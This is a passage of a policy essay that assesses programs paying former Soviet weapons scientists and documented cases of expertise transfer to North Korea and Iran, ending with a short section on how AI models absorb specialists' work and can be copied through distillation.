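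An official at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory was confident that his $250,000 project supported former biological weapons scientists, until its Russian leader told GAO in July 2007 that neither he nor his institute had ever done such work. The department canceled the project that month. Staff lists also changed after approval. One project to find new biologically active compounds had proposed 27 people but ended up paying 152, and GAO found no sign that the department had checked the additional people.

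### Jobs on paper

The count of 2,790 jobs came from a yearly survey in which companies and institutes reported their own results, and nobody audited the answers. In 9 of the 32 commercial successes that the department listed, the job figure was an estimate or was based on assumptions. An official at a large American company said he got his figure by dividing what his firm spent at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of a Russian engineer in its Moscow office.

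The Institute for Nuclear Research, outside Moscow, had reported 350 jobs from making radioactive isotopes. Its officials told GAO that no more than 160 people worked on isotopes there, most of them part-time. They could not account for jobs at other institutes that had once taken part, so the actual shortfall may be smaller. In another case, the department credited a project on thorium reactor fuel with 510 jobs, but a separate department contract had paid for more than 400 of them. By the time of the audit, no more than 12 people still worked on anything related.

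Of the 2,790 jobs, 898 were part-time. A scientist with a part-time job could stay on staff at his old institute and keep doing research with weapons uses, as a grant holder could. The thorium jobs came from government contracts, so they were not evidence that a scientist had found work that would outlast foreign aid.

The short-term half of the plan also had trouble. Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes reported waiting between three months and a year for their pay. A salary supplement that arrives a year late gives a scientist little reason to refuse another offer in the meantime. In September 2007 the program held about $30 million in unspent money, more than Congress had given it for the year.

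### The department's reply

The Department of Energy accepted eight of GAO's eleven recommendations. It objected that GAO had relied on a sample picked by judgment and had ignored improvements already under way. It also refused to reassess the program, saying it had already done so and found the program still necessary. GAO answered that those earlier reviews, from 2004 and 2006, had covered all of the department's work with weapons scientists, including a program for Russia's closed cities that had since ended.

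The department was right about the sample. The 97 projects leave out most of the early ones, in which American weapons laboratories worked directly with Soviet ones. Those early projects may well have had more weapons scientists, so the 54 percent could be too high for the program as a whole. But the department had no better figure, and its officials conceded that the 16,770 included people with no weapons experience.

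The Department of Energy reassessed the program after a congressional hearing. In October 2008 the Secretary of Energy wrote that the program still served American interests. A review of every payment since 1994 had found at least one institute of possible concern, and the department canceled two projects there. It also decided to end more than 50 projects at lower-priority institutes by 2010. According to GAO, the department's intelligence office now checked the names of all foreign participants, which the laboratories had said they had neither the time nor the means to do.

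### What a head count leaves out

Suppose the department had known exactly how many weapons scientists it paid. The number of sales it prevented would still depend on two unknowns:

sales prevented = N × (p₀ − p₁)

N is the number of people paid, p₀ is the chance that one of them would have sold expertise without the money, and p₁ is the chance that he sells it despite being paid. A head count gives only N. If 1 in 100 of the 16,770 would have sold something and the payments halved that chance, the program prevented about 84 sales. If only 1 in 1,000 would have, it prevented about 8, and if none would have, it prevented none. The department would have reported 16,770 in all three cases.

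The formula also treats every sale as equally harmful, when some are worse than others. By 2007 the department itself believed that the danger of mass migration had passed but that "targeted recruitment" remained, meaning that a foreign program would pick out a few people with skills it lacked. A large N does little to reduce that threat unless those few are among the people paid. Participants without weapons experience raise N but barely change the danger.

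By then p₀ had probably fallen as well. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes told GAO that salaries now arrived regularly and that there was little danger of their people moving to hostile countries. A senior official of Russia's atomic energy agency said his country's scientists no longer posed a risk, but his position gave him little choice about saying so. The State Department's actions are better evidence. It paid for the American share of the Moscow center and had started to "graduate" institutes that could pay their staff and attract other funding. The Energy Department was still supporting 35 projects at 17 of those institutes.

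The Energy Department had meanwhile set a goal of engaging 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015. It started from an old estimate of 60,000 dangerous specialists, which Schweitzer also gives, and subtracted those whom other programs were already paying and those it assumed had left weapons work. In 2006 it acknowledged that the 60,000 had shrunk to about 35,000 but kept the goal. It later dropped its targets for people and for jobs. According to GAO, by September 2011 the only performance measure left was how much money others contributed for each American dollar. That is a fair test of whether partners value a project, but it is even less related to sales of expertise than the head count was.

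### Asking the scientists

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, asked scientists directly what they would do. They published the results in *International Security* as *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarizes a December 2004 lecture in which Ball presented the results.

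In 2002 and 2003, researchers surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into any institute it controlled, so the sample included no one from the laboratories that designed Soviet warheads. The State Department paid for the survey to evaluate its support for science in Russia. Half of the respondents had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied for one and failed, and 38 percent had never applied.

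Of the scientists surveyed, 21 percent said they would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 percent among those who had received Western grants and 25 percent among everyone else. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing. Scientists who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing than the rest.

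The percentages do not quite add up. If 12 percent of one half of the sample and 25 percent of the other half answered yes, the total should be 18.5 percent. Missing answers or weighting could explain the difference, which is too small to affect the main finding. The 13-point gap between the halves is too large to blame on chance. With about 300 people in each group, it is roughly four times the standard error, the usual measure of random variation. Respondents from the same institute probably resemble each other, which makes the true margin of error wider, but probably not wide enough to account for the gap.

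A conference paper also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reported that Russian grants did not lower scientists' willingness to go. Ball said in her lecture that people with Western grants were less willing than people with only Russian grants.

Most respondents felt responsible for how others used their research, and a majority favored controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a companion article on 602 Russian scientists, reports that younger scientists more often put the individual ahead of society, which fits their greater willingness to leave. This complicates GAO's complaint about the 972 young people on the Energy Department's projects, because those with the least weapons knowledge to sell may have been the most willing to leave.

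### Did the grants change anyone's mind?

Ball concluded that "the programs work", but her figures show only that grant holders were less willing to go. The grants were not awarded at random, so the money may not explain the difference. A scientist who wins a Western grant has usually met Western colleagues and wants to work with them, and he may never have been tempted to work for Iran. At the Moscow center, a Russian agency also chose which proposals went forward. If it held back people it distrusted, the grant holders would have looked more loyal even if the money had changed nothing.

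The 12 percent who had applied and failed would make a better comparison, because they had wanted Western money too, but Ball's figures combine them with people who never applied. Only about 70 people had applied and failed, so even a separate percentage for them would have had a margin of error of about 10 points.

Russian grants were not associated with lower willingness. They should have been if grants merely went to abler or more energetic scientists, who had better prospects at home, so talent alone is an unlikely explanation. Western grants may have been larger, or they may have given scientists foreign colleagues and a reputation they did not want to lose, which is roughly what the National Research Council had hoped for in 1996. They may also have gone to people who already leaned toward the West. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

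Respondents also had reasons to answer inaccurately. A scientist living on Western grants would be unlikely to tell a survey funded by the State Department that he might move to North Korea. A scientist without a grant had some reason to sound tempted, since the money went to people whom Western governments feared losing. Both motives would widen the gap between the groups' answers even if the grants didn't change what anyone would actually do.

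Saying yes to the survey question is also very different from selling secrets. A fifth of 60,000 specialists would be 12,000 people, yet Schweitzer wrote in 2000 that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets. To move, a scientist needs an offer, permission to travel and a family willing to come. The question was about working in one's own field, so a chemist could say yes with only a teaching post in Damascus in mind. It was also about moving abroad, so it did not cover scientists who stay at home and sell advice on short trips, which Schweitzer considered the likelier route.

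Ball and Gerber also found that weapons experience did not affect scientists' answers. Read generously, this helps their case, because it suggests that the answers of ordinary chemists and physicists are a fair guide to those of weapons scientists. But the weapons scientists they reached worked outside the atomic ministry, and some people with secret careers may have denied having them. We therefore can't infer from this finding how a warhead designer at Arzamas-16 would have answered.

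If it does hold, it strengthens the auditors' case. If a grant lowers willingness equally in a weapons engineer and a botanist, the engineer's grant prevents far more harm, because only he has expertise that a weapons program could use. Spending two-fifths of the pay on people who claimed no weapons experience would be a poor use of the money even if every grant worked as Ball believed.

### Two physicists and a cut-off date

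Survey comparisons would be more convincing if grants had been awarded at random. The International Science Foundation's $500 emergency grants, which the financier George Soros paid for in 1993, came close to this. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2011) used the foundation's rules to estimate the grants' effects. She estimates that $500 was about a year's salary rather than five months', because many scientists earned far less than the usual estimate.

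The foundation wanted to pay people within months, so it used a simple test. Applicants needed three articles in approved journals since 1988. They also had to sign a statement that they meant to spend most of 1993 on research, had earned no more than $1,000 the year before and had not worked abroad for more than three months of that year. Everyone who applied and met the conditions received the money.

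Ganguli imagines two physicists of about the same age, both in Moscow. Each published two articles in 1992. One had published another in 1988 and the other in 1987, so only the first qualified for the grant. Neither could have known at the time that the date would matter. If scientists whose earlier article came out in 1988 later did better than those whose article came out in 1987, the grant is the most likely reason.

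Not everyone who qualified applied, and some records were faulty, so crossing the line raised a scientist's chance of having a grant by only 15 percentage points. Ganguli therefore divides the difference in outcomes at the line by the difference in the chance of a grant. Scientists just past the line published about 0.4 more articles in 1994–1997, and dividing by 0.15 gives about 2.6 more articles for each person who received a grant because he had just qualified. Her regression estimate for the same years is lower, at 1.9 more articles. Scientists who just missed the line published 1.7 articles on average.

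The grant had an even larger effect on careers. Of those who just missed it, half were still publishing in 1998–2002, and the grant raised that share by 40 percentage points. The gain came from outside Moscow, where other money was scarcer. In Moscow, the grant had no measurable effect on whether people stayed in science. Among Muscovites who kept publishing, it cut emigration by 32 percentage points, but Ganguli found no significant effect on emigration overall.

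These are very large effects for a single payment of $500. The method also tends to produce noisy estimates, because it multiplies every difference at the eligibility cut-off by more than six. When Ganguli compared everyone just eligible with everyone just ineligible, whether or not they applied, the gain was about 20 percent more articles a year. She also tested two false cut-offs, where eligibility didn't change, and found no jump at either. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

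Money did not always keep people at home. The foundation also gave $1,000 to the research teams of about 2,000 top scientists, and the leaders of those teams seem to have become more likely to emigrate, probably because a productive laboratory made them attractive to foreign employers. Ganguli notes that even the $500 could have bought a plane ticket. Payments that keep a scientist's work going also keep him valuable to others, which matters more when he works on weapons.

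Ganguli measured articles, citations, staying in science and emigration. She did not measure whether scientists sold their expertise, and few of the basic researchers she studied had built weapons. Her measures would also work poorly for weapons scientists. She counts a scientist as having left science if he published nothing, and as having emigrated if he published from a foreign address. An engineer who joined a secret missile program abroad would probably publish nothing, so he would be counted as having left science, the same as a colleague who had opened a shop.

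### What a real test would need

Ganguli's design would have suited the Moscow center, whose American reviewers already gave each proposal a priority rating. A study could have followed teams just above and just below the point where the money ran out for years, recording the same things about both groups, such as where they worked, which countries they visited, whom they advised and taught, and who tried to recruit them. The center visited its grant holders every year and had no reason to visit the teams it turned down, so its own records would have shown trouble more often among the people it paid.

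Sales of weapons expertise are also rare, so the effect of grants on them would be hard to measure even with perfect records. Suppose 1 weapons scientist in 1,000 would sell, and grants cut that to 1 in 2,000. A study with the usual four-in-five chance of detecting the difference would need about 47,000 people with grants and another 47,000 without, more in total than all of Schweitzer's specialists. If the rate were 1 in 100 and grants halved it, about 4,700 people in each group would be enough, and the center had paid that many by 1996. Such a study could therefore have detected the effect only if sales were common, and the evidence from the 1990s suggests they were rare.

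Counting approaches by foreign recruiters might have been more practical, since approaches must be more common than sales. But Congress had barred the Energy Department from funding any scientist who, in the department's judgment, had been in contact with a country of concern about such weapons. The rule kept money from some of the wrong people, but it also gave honest scientists a good reason not to report contacts such as a phone call from an Iranian.

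Russian officials made all of this harder. Staff at the Moscow center told GAO that the government would not hand over scientists' résumés, and Ball and Gerber could not enter the nuclear institutes. Western governments did not know which country many former weapons scientists were in. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, a Pentagon adviser estimates that about 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the organization behind much of the Soviet biological weapons program, had left the former Soviet Union. No one knew how many of them had gone to countries suspected of wanting biological weapons.

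## Expertise that got out: consultants, emigrants and foreign students

Some transfers became known because police stopped a flight, inspectors interviewed a consultant or journalists came across a recruiter's business card. The evidence ranges from official admissions to a single newspaper story.

### Missile engineers for North Korea

The best-documented attempt to hire a whole group of Soviet weapons scientists took place in Miass, a town in the Urals where the Makeyev Design Bureau was responsible for the Soviet navy's submarine-launched missiles and the short-range Scud. According to the *Chronology of North Korea’s Missile Trade and Developments*, a collection of dated press reports compiled by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a Russian named Anatoliy Rubtsov began recruiting specialists there in February 1992. He offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month, at least 15 times a mid-level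 researcher's usual pay, and at least 60 people eventually became involved. Wages in such towns stayed low for years. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2001) reported on a survey of eight nuclear and missile cities, where 62 percent of workers earned less than $50 a month and some specialists said they would like to work abroad.

Rubtsov posed as a government official but worked for North Korea. In The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure*, a Russian security official says a man claiming Moscow's authority asked officials in Miass whether employees would like to work in China or North Korea. The design bureau was short of money, and the workers were interested. The false credentials probably mattered as much as the pay. Schweitzer believed that few scientists still working in sensitive laboratories would respond to a foreign approach without official permission, which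 Rubtsov pretended to have.

Ten of the recruits went to North Korea in August 1992 to check that the offer was real. On 15 October police stopped 32 engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, and on 5 November they stopped a second group, bringing the total to 64. The authorities held the October group at a rest house near Moscow for two months before letting them go home to Miass. Russia expelled two North Korean diplomats and threatened to suspend relations. In January 1993 North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear scientists.

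The Office of Technology Assessment thought the affair might have been a sting and dated it to December 1992, probably because South Korean radio reported it that month. The August trip and the expulsions make a sting less likely, although the security service could have known about Rubtsov for months before it acted. South Korean media also reported that Russia had stopped two groups of nuclear physicists, one of them at Khabarovsk in the Russian Far East. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies treats the nuclear and missile groups as separate but notes that Khabarovsk reportedly had no scheduled flights to North Korea. The Independent called the missile engineers "nuclear weapons specialists", so some of the reported physicists may have been missile engineers.

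It is much less clear whether anyone from Miass later worked for North Korea. According to IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials concluded that some of the scientists eventually got there and offered blueprints and advice. The same story dates the airport arrests to the summer of 1993, which conflicts with reports from the time. It also describes better evidence. North Korea's Musudan missile, which it tested successfully in June 2016, appears to use the same engine and many of the same features as the R-27, a submarine missile that the Makeyev bureau designed.

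This resemblance suggests that the design reached North Korea, but it does not show how. An engineer could have reproduced it from memory, someone could have sold the drawings, or North Korea could have bought old missiles and taken them apart. The successful test came 24 years after Rubtsov's visit, so whatever help the engineers gave did not produce a quick copy. Experts in the Los Angeles Times' 2000 article *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests* agreed about the 1992 detentions but disagreed about whether Russian help had continued. One of them, John Pike, said the paper trail had ended eight years earlier. Shuster (2018), in *Did Ukrainian Scientists Arm North Korea's Nuclear Power?*, claims that North Korea could not launch warheads without Russian or Ukrainian technology.

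North Korea could have put the engineers to good use. It was already selling modified Scuds to Iran and Syria, and it had its own factories and a test site. In early 1992 a Pentagon analyst thought its new missile, the Nodong, would need a lot of foreign technology, especially for guidance. The Nodong was meant to reach at least 1,000 kilometers. In May 1993 North Korea fired four missiles, two of them thought to be Nodongs, and none flew farther than 500 kilometers.

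### Danilenko in Iran

The most serious case of a single consultant concerns Iran's nuclear program. In the annex to IAEA (2011), the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, reported "strong indications" that an unnamed "foreign expert" had helped Iran develop a system for setting off explosives evenly around a sphere and a way of measuring such explosions. A nuclear weapons program would need both. A member state had told the agency that he had spent much of his career on this technology in his own country's weapons program.

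Albright, Brannan and colleagues (2011), in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, used other agency documents to identify him as Vyacheslav Danilenko. Born in 1934, Danilenko worked for three decades at the Chelyabinsk-70 warhead laboratory. He studied how explosive shocks compress materials, including graphite, which turns into tiny diamonds under enough pressure. After leaving in 1989 or 1991, he moved to Ukraine and started a company in Kyiv that made these nanodiamonds for industry. The company was struggling by the mid-1990s, and in 1995 he wrote to the Iranian embassy to offer his services. Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, who headed Iran's Physics Research Center, replied, and the two men signed a contract.

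The payment programs would easily have missed Danilenko. The Moscow center paid scientists through projects that their institutes proposed, and he had left his institute before the center existed. He was a Ukrainian businessman with an unusual skill and too few customers, and he approached Iran himself.

The IAEA confirmed in three separate ways, including by asking him, that Danilenko had been in Iran. Its final assessment, IAEA (2015), adds that Iran also confirmed his presence between 1996 and 2001 and said that his work concerned nanodiamonds. Danilenko told the agency that he had given lectures and built a cylinder for containing explosions, which he said was not designed for experiments on spheres. He also said he could not rule out that others had used his information for different purposes.

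Danilenko denied helping with a weapon. In a telephone interview with RFE/RL, he called the agency's description of him "black PR" and said he understood nothing of nuclear physics and was a "computer dummy". He argued that Iran would never have let him leave so freely if he had known its secrets. According to 6abc's *Russian scientist denies helping Iran build bomb* (2011), he also told the newspaper Kommersant that he had not founded the Iranian nuclear program. But the IAEA had said that he knew about explosives, which he did not dispute. It had not called him a nuclear physicist or the program's founder.

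Gareth Porter (2011) defended Danilenko in *IAEA's "Soviet Nuclear Scientist" Never Worked on Weapons*, writing that he had worked only on nanodiamonds from the beginning of his career. Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, answered by citing Danilenko's published research, which included inward-moving explosions and the instruments for measuring them. Danilenko was a real diamond specialist, as Porter says, but this does not clear him. Diamond synthesis and warhead design draw on the same knowledge of shock waves, and leading weapons experts had started the diamond research at Chelyabinsk-70.

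David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, thought it made no sense for the head of a secret nuclear organization to hire Danilenko for his work on diamonds. The IAEA also had evidence that Iran ran a test in 2003 using a measuring technique very similar to one Danilenko had described in a paper more than ten years earlier. The similarity is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that he taught the technique in person, because Iran could have learned it from the paper. Albright pointed out that Danilenko risked arrest under Russian secrecy laws if he admitted anything. His denial is therefore weak evidence of his innocence.

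Part of the case against Danilenko concerns a large steel chamber for explosive tests. Member states told the IAEA that Iran had installed it in 2000 at Parchin, a military site near Tehran, and its dimensions matched those of a chamber in Danilenko's publications. Diplomats told the Associated Press that his son-in-law had said Danilenko supervised its construction. In *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, Kelley (2015) doubted that the chamber had ever existed. He estimated that the steel vessel would weigh about 200 tonnes and the concrete around it about 700. He argued that Iran could not have designed and built it in a few months, or removed it without the trucks appearing in satellite images. He suspected that the allegation came from a book about a project in Russia.

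Senior IAEA officials visited the building in September 2015 and found no chamber. In December, after Kelley wrote, the agency reported that newly bought satellite images supported earlier signs of a large cylindrical object at the site in summer 2000. Samples from the building did not support Iran's claim that it had stored chemicals for explosives there. Iran had also rebuilt much of the site since 2012, which the agency said had seriously undermined its ability to check. Iran was probably hiding something there, but the images cannot show what the cylinder was for or whether Danilenko designed it.

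The agency was cautious in its final wording on Danilenko's role, writing that Iran "could have benefitted" from him. It found that the explosive technology Iran developed was relevant to a nuclear weapon and to a small number of other uses, and that Iran had coordinated its weapons-related work until the end of 2003. Danilenko probably helped with that work, but this has not been proven.

### Recruiters at the biological institutes

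In December 1998 The New York Times reported that Iran had offered former biological weapons scientists in Russia, Kazakhstan and Moldova as much as $5,000 a month. Grants from the Moscow center paid $400 to $700 a month, according to Issues in Science and Technology, so the best Iranian offers were at least seven times as high. The reporters found Iranian business cards at several institutes near Moscow. Many of the first contacts came from Mehdi Rezayat, a pharmacologist who called himself a scientific adviser to Iran's president.

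The Iranian visitors usually said they wanted scientific exchanges or trade, but two Russian scientists said the visitors had asked them outright to help develop biological weapons. The Iranians were especially interested in genetic engineering and in microbes that destroy crops. Most of the scientists refused. Valeriy Lipkin, deputy director of an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, said his institute had turned down a 1997 invitation for him and his colleagues to work temporarily in Tehran. But scientists the reporters interviewed said at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran.

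The evidence that Iran was recruiting is stronger than the evidence that it succeeded. Business cards and offers to named people are hard to explain any other way. But the five who went are anonymous, and their colleagues may not have known what they did in Iran. Schweitzer was visiting the same institutes at the time to look for joint public health projects, and he raised the matter with acquaintances in Tehran a few months later. They told him that Washington was paranoid but that Iran had a right to prepare for any kind of attack. He thought Iran probably wanted a capability it could use as the situation required, and that its leaders did not distinguish sharply between defense and offense.

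Some scientists looked for buyers. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992. In May 1993 he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. Neither replied. His account is probably true, since it embarrasses him, and it shows that a scientist willing to sell his expertise could fail to find a buyer.

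Domaradskij also described a theft in 1984, when Soviet security was still strict. A scientist named Anisimov moved from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk to a civilian one and took with him a sample of a drug-resistant strain of tularemia, a bacterial disease, to finish a doctorate on it. He denied it, but the culture carried a biochemical marker found only in the Sverdlovsk strain, so it could be traced to its source, unlike most copied documents. According to Domaradskij, senior officials covered the matter up.

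Foreign agents were also enlisting scientists in weapons projects inside Russia, often under cover of ordinary business, according to an article in Issues in Science and Technology. The article suggested that other scientists might be advising by e-mail or selling copied documents, but it gave no confirmed example of either.

### Teaching foreign students

In July 1998 Russia's Federal Security Service closed a program for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg, citing national security. The United States had complained repeatedly that the students were learning missile technology. Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, called the problem "brain drain through training" and considered it by then one of the main ways weapons knowledge left the former Soviet states.

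Foreign students take home part of what their teacher knows, even if he never emigrates. AI developers do something similar, called distillation, when they train one model on another's answers. Suppose an engineer works 2,000 hours a year. If he emigrates, the foreign program gains those hours. If he stays and spends 100 hours teaching 20 students, the program gains 20 people who can each work 2,000 hours a year, or 40,000 in total. Their work will be worse than his for a long time, but they can also teach others.

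What the students take home depends on how they are taught. Lectures pass on what a textbook could, while a year in a laboratory beside an experienced engineer also passes on some of his practical skill. The St. Petersburg closure confirms that the program existed and that Russian officials considered it dangerous, but it does not show which kind of teaching the Iranians received. Parrish and Robinson do not say what the students learned or what they did afterward.

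Missile courses are as hard to police as courses on civilian reactors, because much missile engineering is ordinary engineering. In 1999 Parrish and Robinson's colleagues spoke to faculty at Bauman Moscow State Technical University, which Western sources had accused of training Iranian missile specialists, and found that they had a weak grasp of nonproliferation issues. Major technical universities had no course on export controls, so neither teachers nor graduates knew much about the rules. Iran also looked elsewhere for training. The IAEA found that people linked to its weapons-related work had bought, or tried to buy, equipment and services, including courses on shock waves and other topics relevant to nuclear explosives.

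Grants did little to stop scientists from teaching foreign students. A scientist with a grant from the Moscow center could still teach foreigners, just as he could still do weapons research, and Parrish and Robinson found that the American programs had not concentrated on universities. A government order was more effective. Unlike a consultant's private trips, a degree program has a building, a budget and a list of students, so the security service could close it once it chose to.

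### Less certain reports

Newspapers, officials and opposition groups also reported transfers that no outside source has confirmed. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press* lists some of the largest, including China's alleged recruitment of up to a thousand weapons specialists. The table gives the main reports and the reasons to believe or doubt them.

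| Reported transfer | Origin of the report | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| China recruits up to 1,000 Russian weapons specialists, 1993 | Press reports listed by the Wisconsin Project | The number is an upper limit. Schweitzer also mentions reports that China hired retired specialists in the Urals. |
| Two Russian air-defense firms send staff to Iran on false papers | Russia's Federal Security Service, July 1998, in Parrish and Robinson | Probably true, since it embarrassed Russia. What the staff did in Iran is unknown. |
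| Ukrainian experts help at a North Korean missile launch, August 1998 | Chinese sources, in Parrish and Robinson | Secondhand and anonymous |
| Ukrainian experts help China put several warheads on one missile | Russian sources, in Parrish and Robinson | Russia competed with Ukraine for arms sales |
| Several Russian biological specialists work in Iran, some on one-year contracts | An Iranian opposition group, January 1999, in Issues in Science and Technology | The group wanted to discredit the Iranian government |
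| A Russian institute director gives Iran information on using plant diseases against crops, 1998 | The newspaper Kommersant, in Issues in Science and Technology | One newspaper, but it named the director and the trip |

The reports about China matter less for proliferation, because China already had nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. But they show that wages alone could move large numbers of people when the buyer was nearby and the Russian government did not object.

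In 1993 Schweitzer found a leaflet from a Hong Kong company that claimed to have files on hundreds of Soviet rocket, missile and nuclear experts willing to work abroad. Six years later he still did not know whether the company had placed anyone. The company had reason to exaggerate how many experts it could supply, so the leaflet is better evidence that it expected buyers than that hundreds of experts had signed up.

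### What a newcomer could not bring

Of the cases above, only Danilenko's involves a named Soviet expert who probably advanced a foreign weapons program. Fewer scientists went than governments had feared, and those who went may also have achieved less, because much of their skill depended on the people and equipment around them.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers from the American nuclear weapons laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers used computer programs that simplified the physics of an explosion, and they had to judge when to trust the results. They learned that judgment over years, by working beside older designers and comparing predictions with tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design and testing stopped for a generation, written records would not be enough, and later designers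 would have to reinvent much of the skill.

They also compared how long countries had taken to build their first bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in August 1949, four years later. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain needed more than five years from its formal decision in January 1947 to its first test. The Americans, who had no bomb to copy, had taken about two and a half years after founding Los Alamos to test one. On these figures, knowing how someone else had built a bomb did not enable a country to build its own quickly.

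The comparison partly reflects how hard it is to get plutonium or enriched uranium, which a country needs before it can test a bomb. Making either one takes reactors or enrichment plants, and advice on weapon design can't replace them. The need for tacit knowledge limited what the Soviet Union could do with Fuchs's information, but it still gained a good deal from him. David Holloway, in his history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence on the American one. By that estimate, spying saved two or three years, though Fuchs was not the only spy.

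Biological weapons depend even more on practice, since microbes vary and a procedure that works in one plant can fail in another. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several state programs with that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The staff at Stepnogorsk, a Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan, had the written procedures from an older military plant but needed experienced people from the military sites to make them work. She argues that these skills belong to teams with their own equipment and habits of working together, and that secrecy and poor management can break up those teams even in a well-funded program.

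If she is right, the five or so scientists who reportedly went to Iran would have been much less useful there without the technicians and equipment they were used to. The argument also supports Schweitzer's view that the engineers and technicians who turn a microbe into a weapon mattered more than the famous scientists. The Miass case was more worrying because Rubtsov was recruiting dozens of engineers from one bureau, enough to keep a working team together, for a country that already built missiles.

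Iran's nuclear work allows a rough comparison between help from documents and help from a person. A secret supplier network had given Iran papers on shaping uranium metal for a weapon and may also have passed on design information. In 2015 the IAEA found no sign of Iranian activities that it could trace directly to either. But Iran did develop explosive technology of the kind Danilenko knew, after he had spent about six years lecturing and advising there. Albright and colleagues thought Iran was unlikely to have designed such a sophisticated system alone.

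That is the best evidence from the Soviet case that one consultant can save a program years. It is only one comparison, though, and the work with documents may have been easier to hide. Albright and colleagues did not estimate how much time Danilenko saved, and IAEA officials judged that Iran had not finished the system when it halted the program in 2003. Unlike most recruits, Danilenko also stayed for years and had an employer whose existing staff could learn from him.

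His Iranian colleagues could have kept some of that skill after he left. According to information that member states gave the IAEA, Iran ordered its weapons-related work to stop in late 2003 but kept staff to record what each project had achieved. Such records preserve test results and drawings, and the people who wrote them remember much of the rest.

### Transfers that governments approve

The payment programs depended on the Russian government wanting its weapons scientists to stay in the country. In 1992 it did, and its police enforced the policy at the airport. But Schweitzer warned in 2000 that Russian security services might relax their rules on secret information if officials in Moscow thought the price was high enough.

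In 1995 an official Russian delegation agreed to sell Iraq a 5,000-liter fermentation vessel in a deal worth millions of dollars. Iraq said it was for making animal feed, but before the 1991 Gulf War it had used a similar feed plant to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin. UN inspectors found the paperwork in an Iraqi ministry in 1997, and it is not known whether Russia delivered the vessel. Also in 1995, gyroscopes from Russian strategic missiles were exported to Iraq, and Parrish and Robinson note that Russia prosecuted no one. The United States later imposed sanctions on several Russian firms over missile technology for Iran, but Russia did not prosecute them either.

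Since 2024 the Russian state has cooperated openly with North Korea. Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a partnership treaty in Pyongyang in June 2024 that provides for cooperation in space, peaceful nuclear energy and other technologies. In May 2025 the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries had set up to monitor sanctions on North Korea, published *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia*. It reported that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, which Russia fired at Ukraine, and that Russia had given North Korea air-defense equipment and data on how North Korean missiles performed, which improved their guidance.

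The evidence on Iran is thinner. In September 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said Russia was sharing technology Iran wanted, including on nuclear issues and space. He gave no details, and his government had an interest in discrediting both countries. The monitoring team's members also oppose Russia, though the team's report is more specific. Neither Blinken nor the team claimed that Russia had handed over a warhead design.

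A salary cannot stop a government from sending its own engineers abroad. A missile engineer whom his government sends to Pyongyang already has a salary and permission to travel, and he may have no right to refuse. A foreign grant would not change the chance that he goes, so p₀ and p₁ in the formula for sales prevented would be equal and the grant would prevent nothing. The data on missile performance did not require an engineer to travel, because Russia collected it by firing North Korea's missiles and could send the results as a file.

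## Expert labor in AI models and copying through a model's answers

Russia could send North Korea its missile data as a file. A company that cannot get the file of a rival's AI model can still copy some of the expert labor recorded in it by asking the model questions and training its own model on the answers.

### How a specialist's work gets into a model

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides training into two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model processes much of the public internet and learns to predict the next piece of text. Specialists wrote some of that text, including journal articles, textbooks and program code, and most of them were writing for human readers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that American developers are themselves accused of using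 such work without permission.

In the second phase, post-training, developers use work that specialists produce for training. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer may pay a chemist to write careful answers to hard questions and then train the model to answer as she did. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader can be a simple program if the problem has one correct number. A program like that can't grade advice to a patient, so someone who knows medicine has to write down what a good answer contains. Specialists also correct errors in the developer's existing data.

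An hour a specialist spends writing grading criteria can contribute more to a model's training than an hour spent writing an answer. The criteria can score thousands of attempts without further work from the specialist, while an answer gives the model one example to imitate.

### The physicians behind HealthBench

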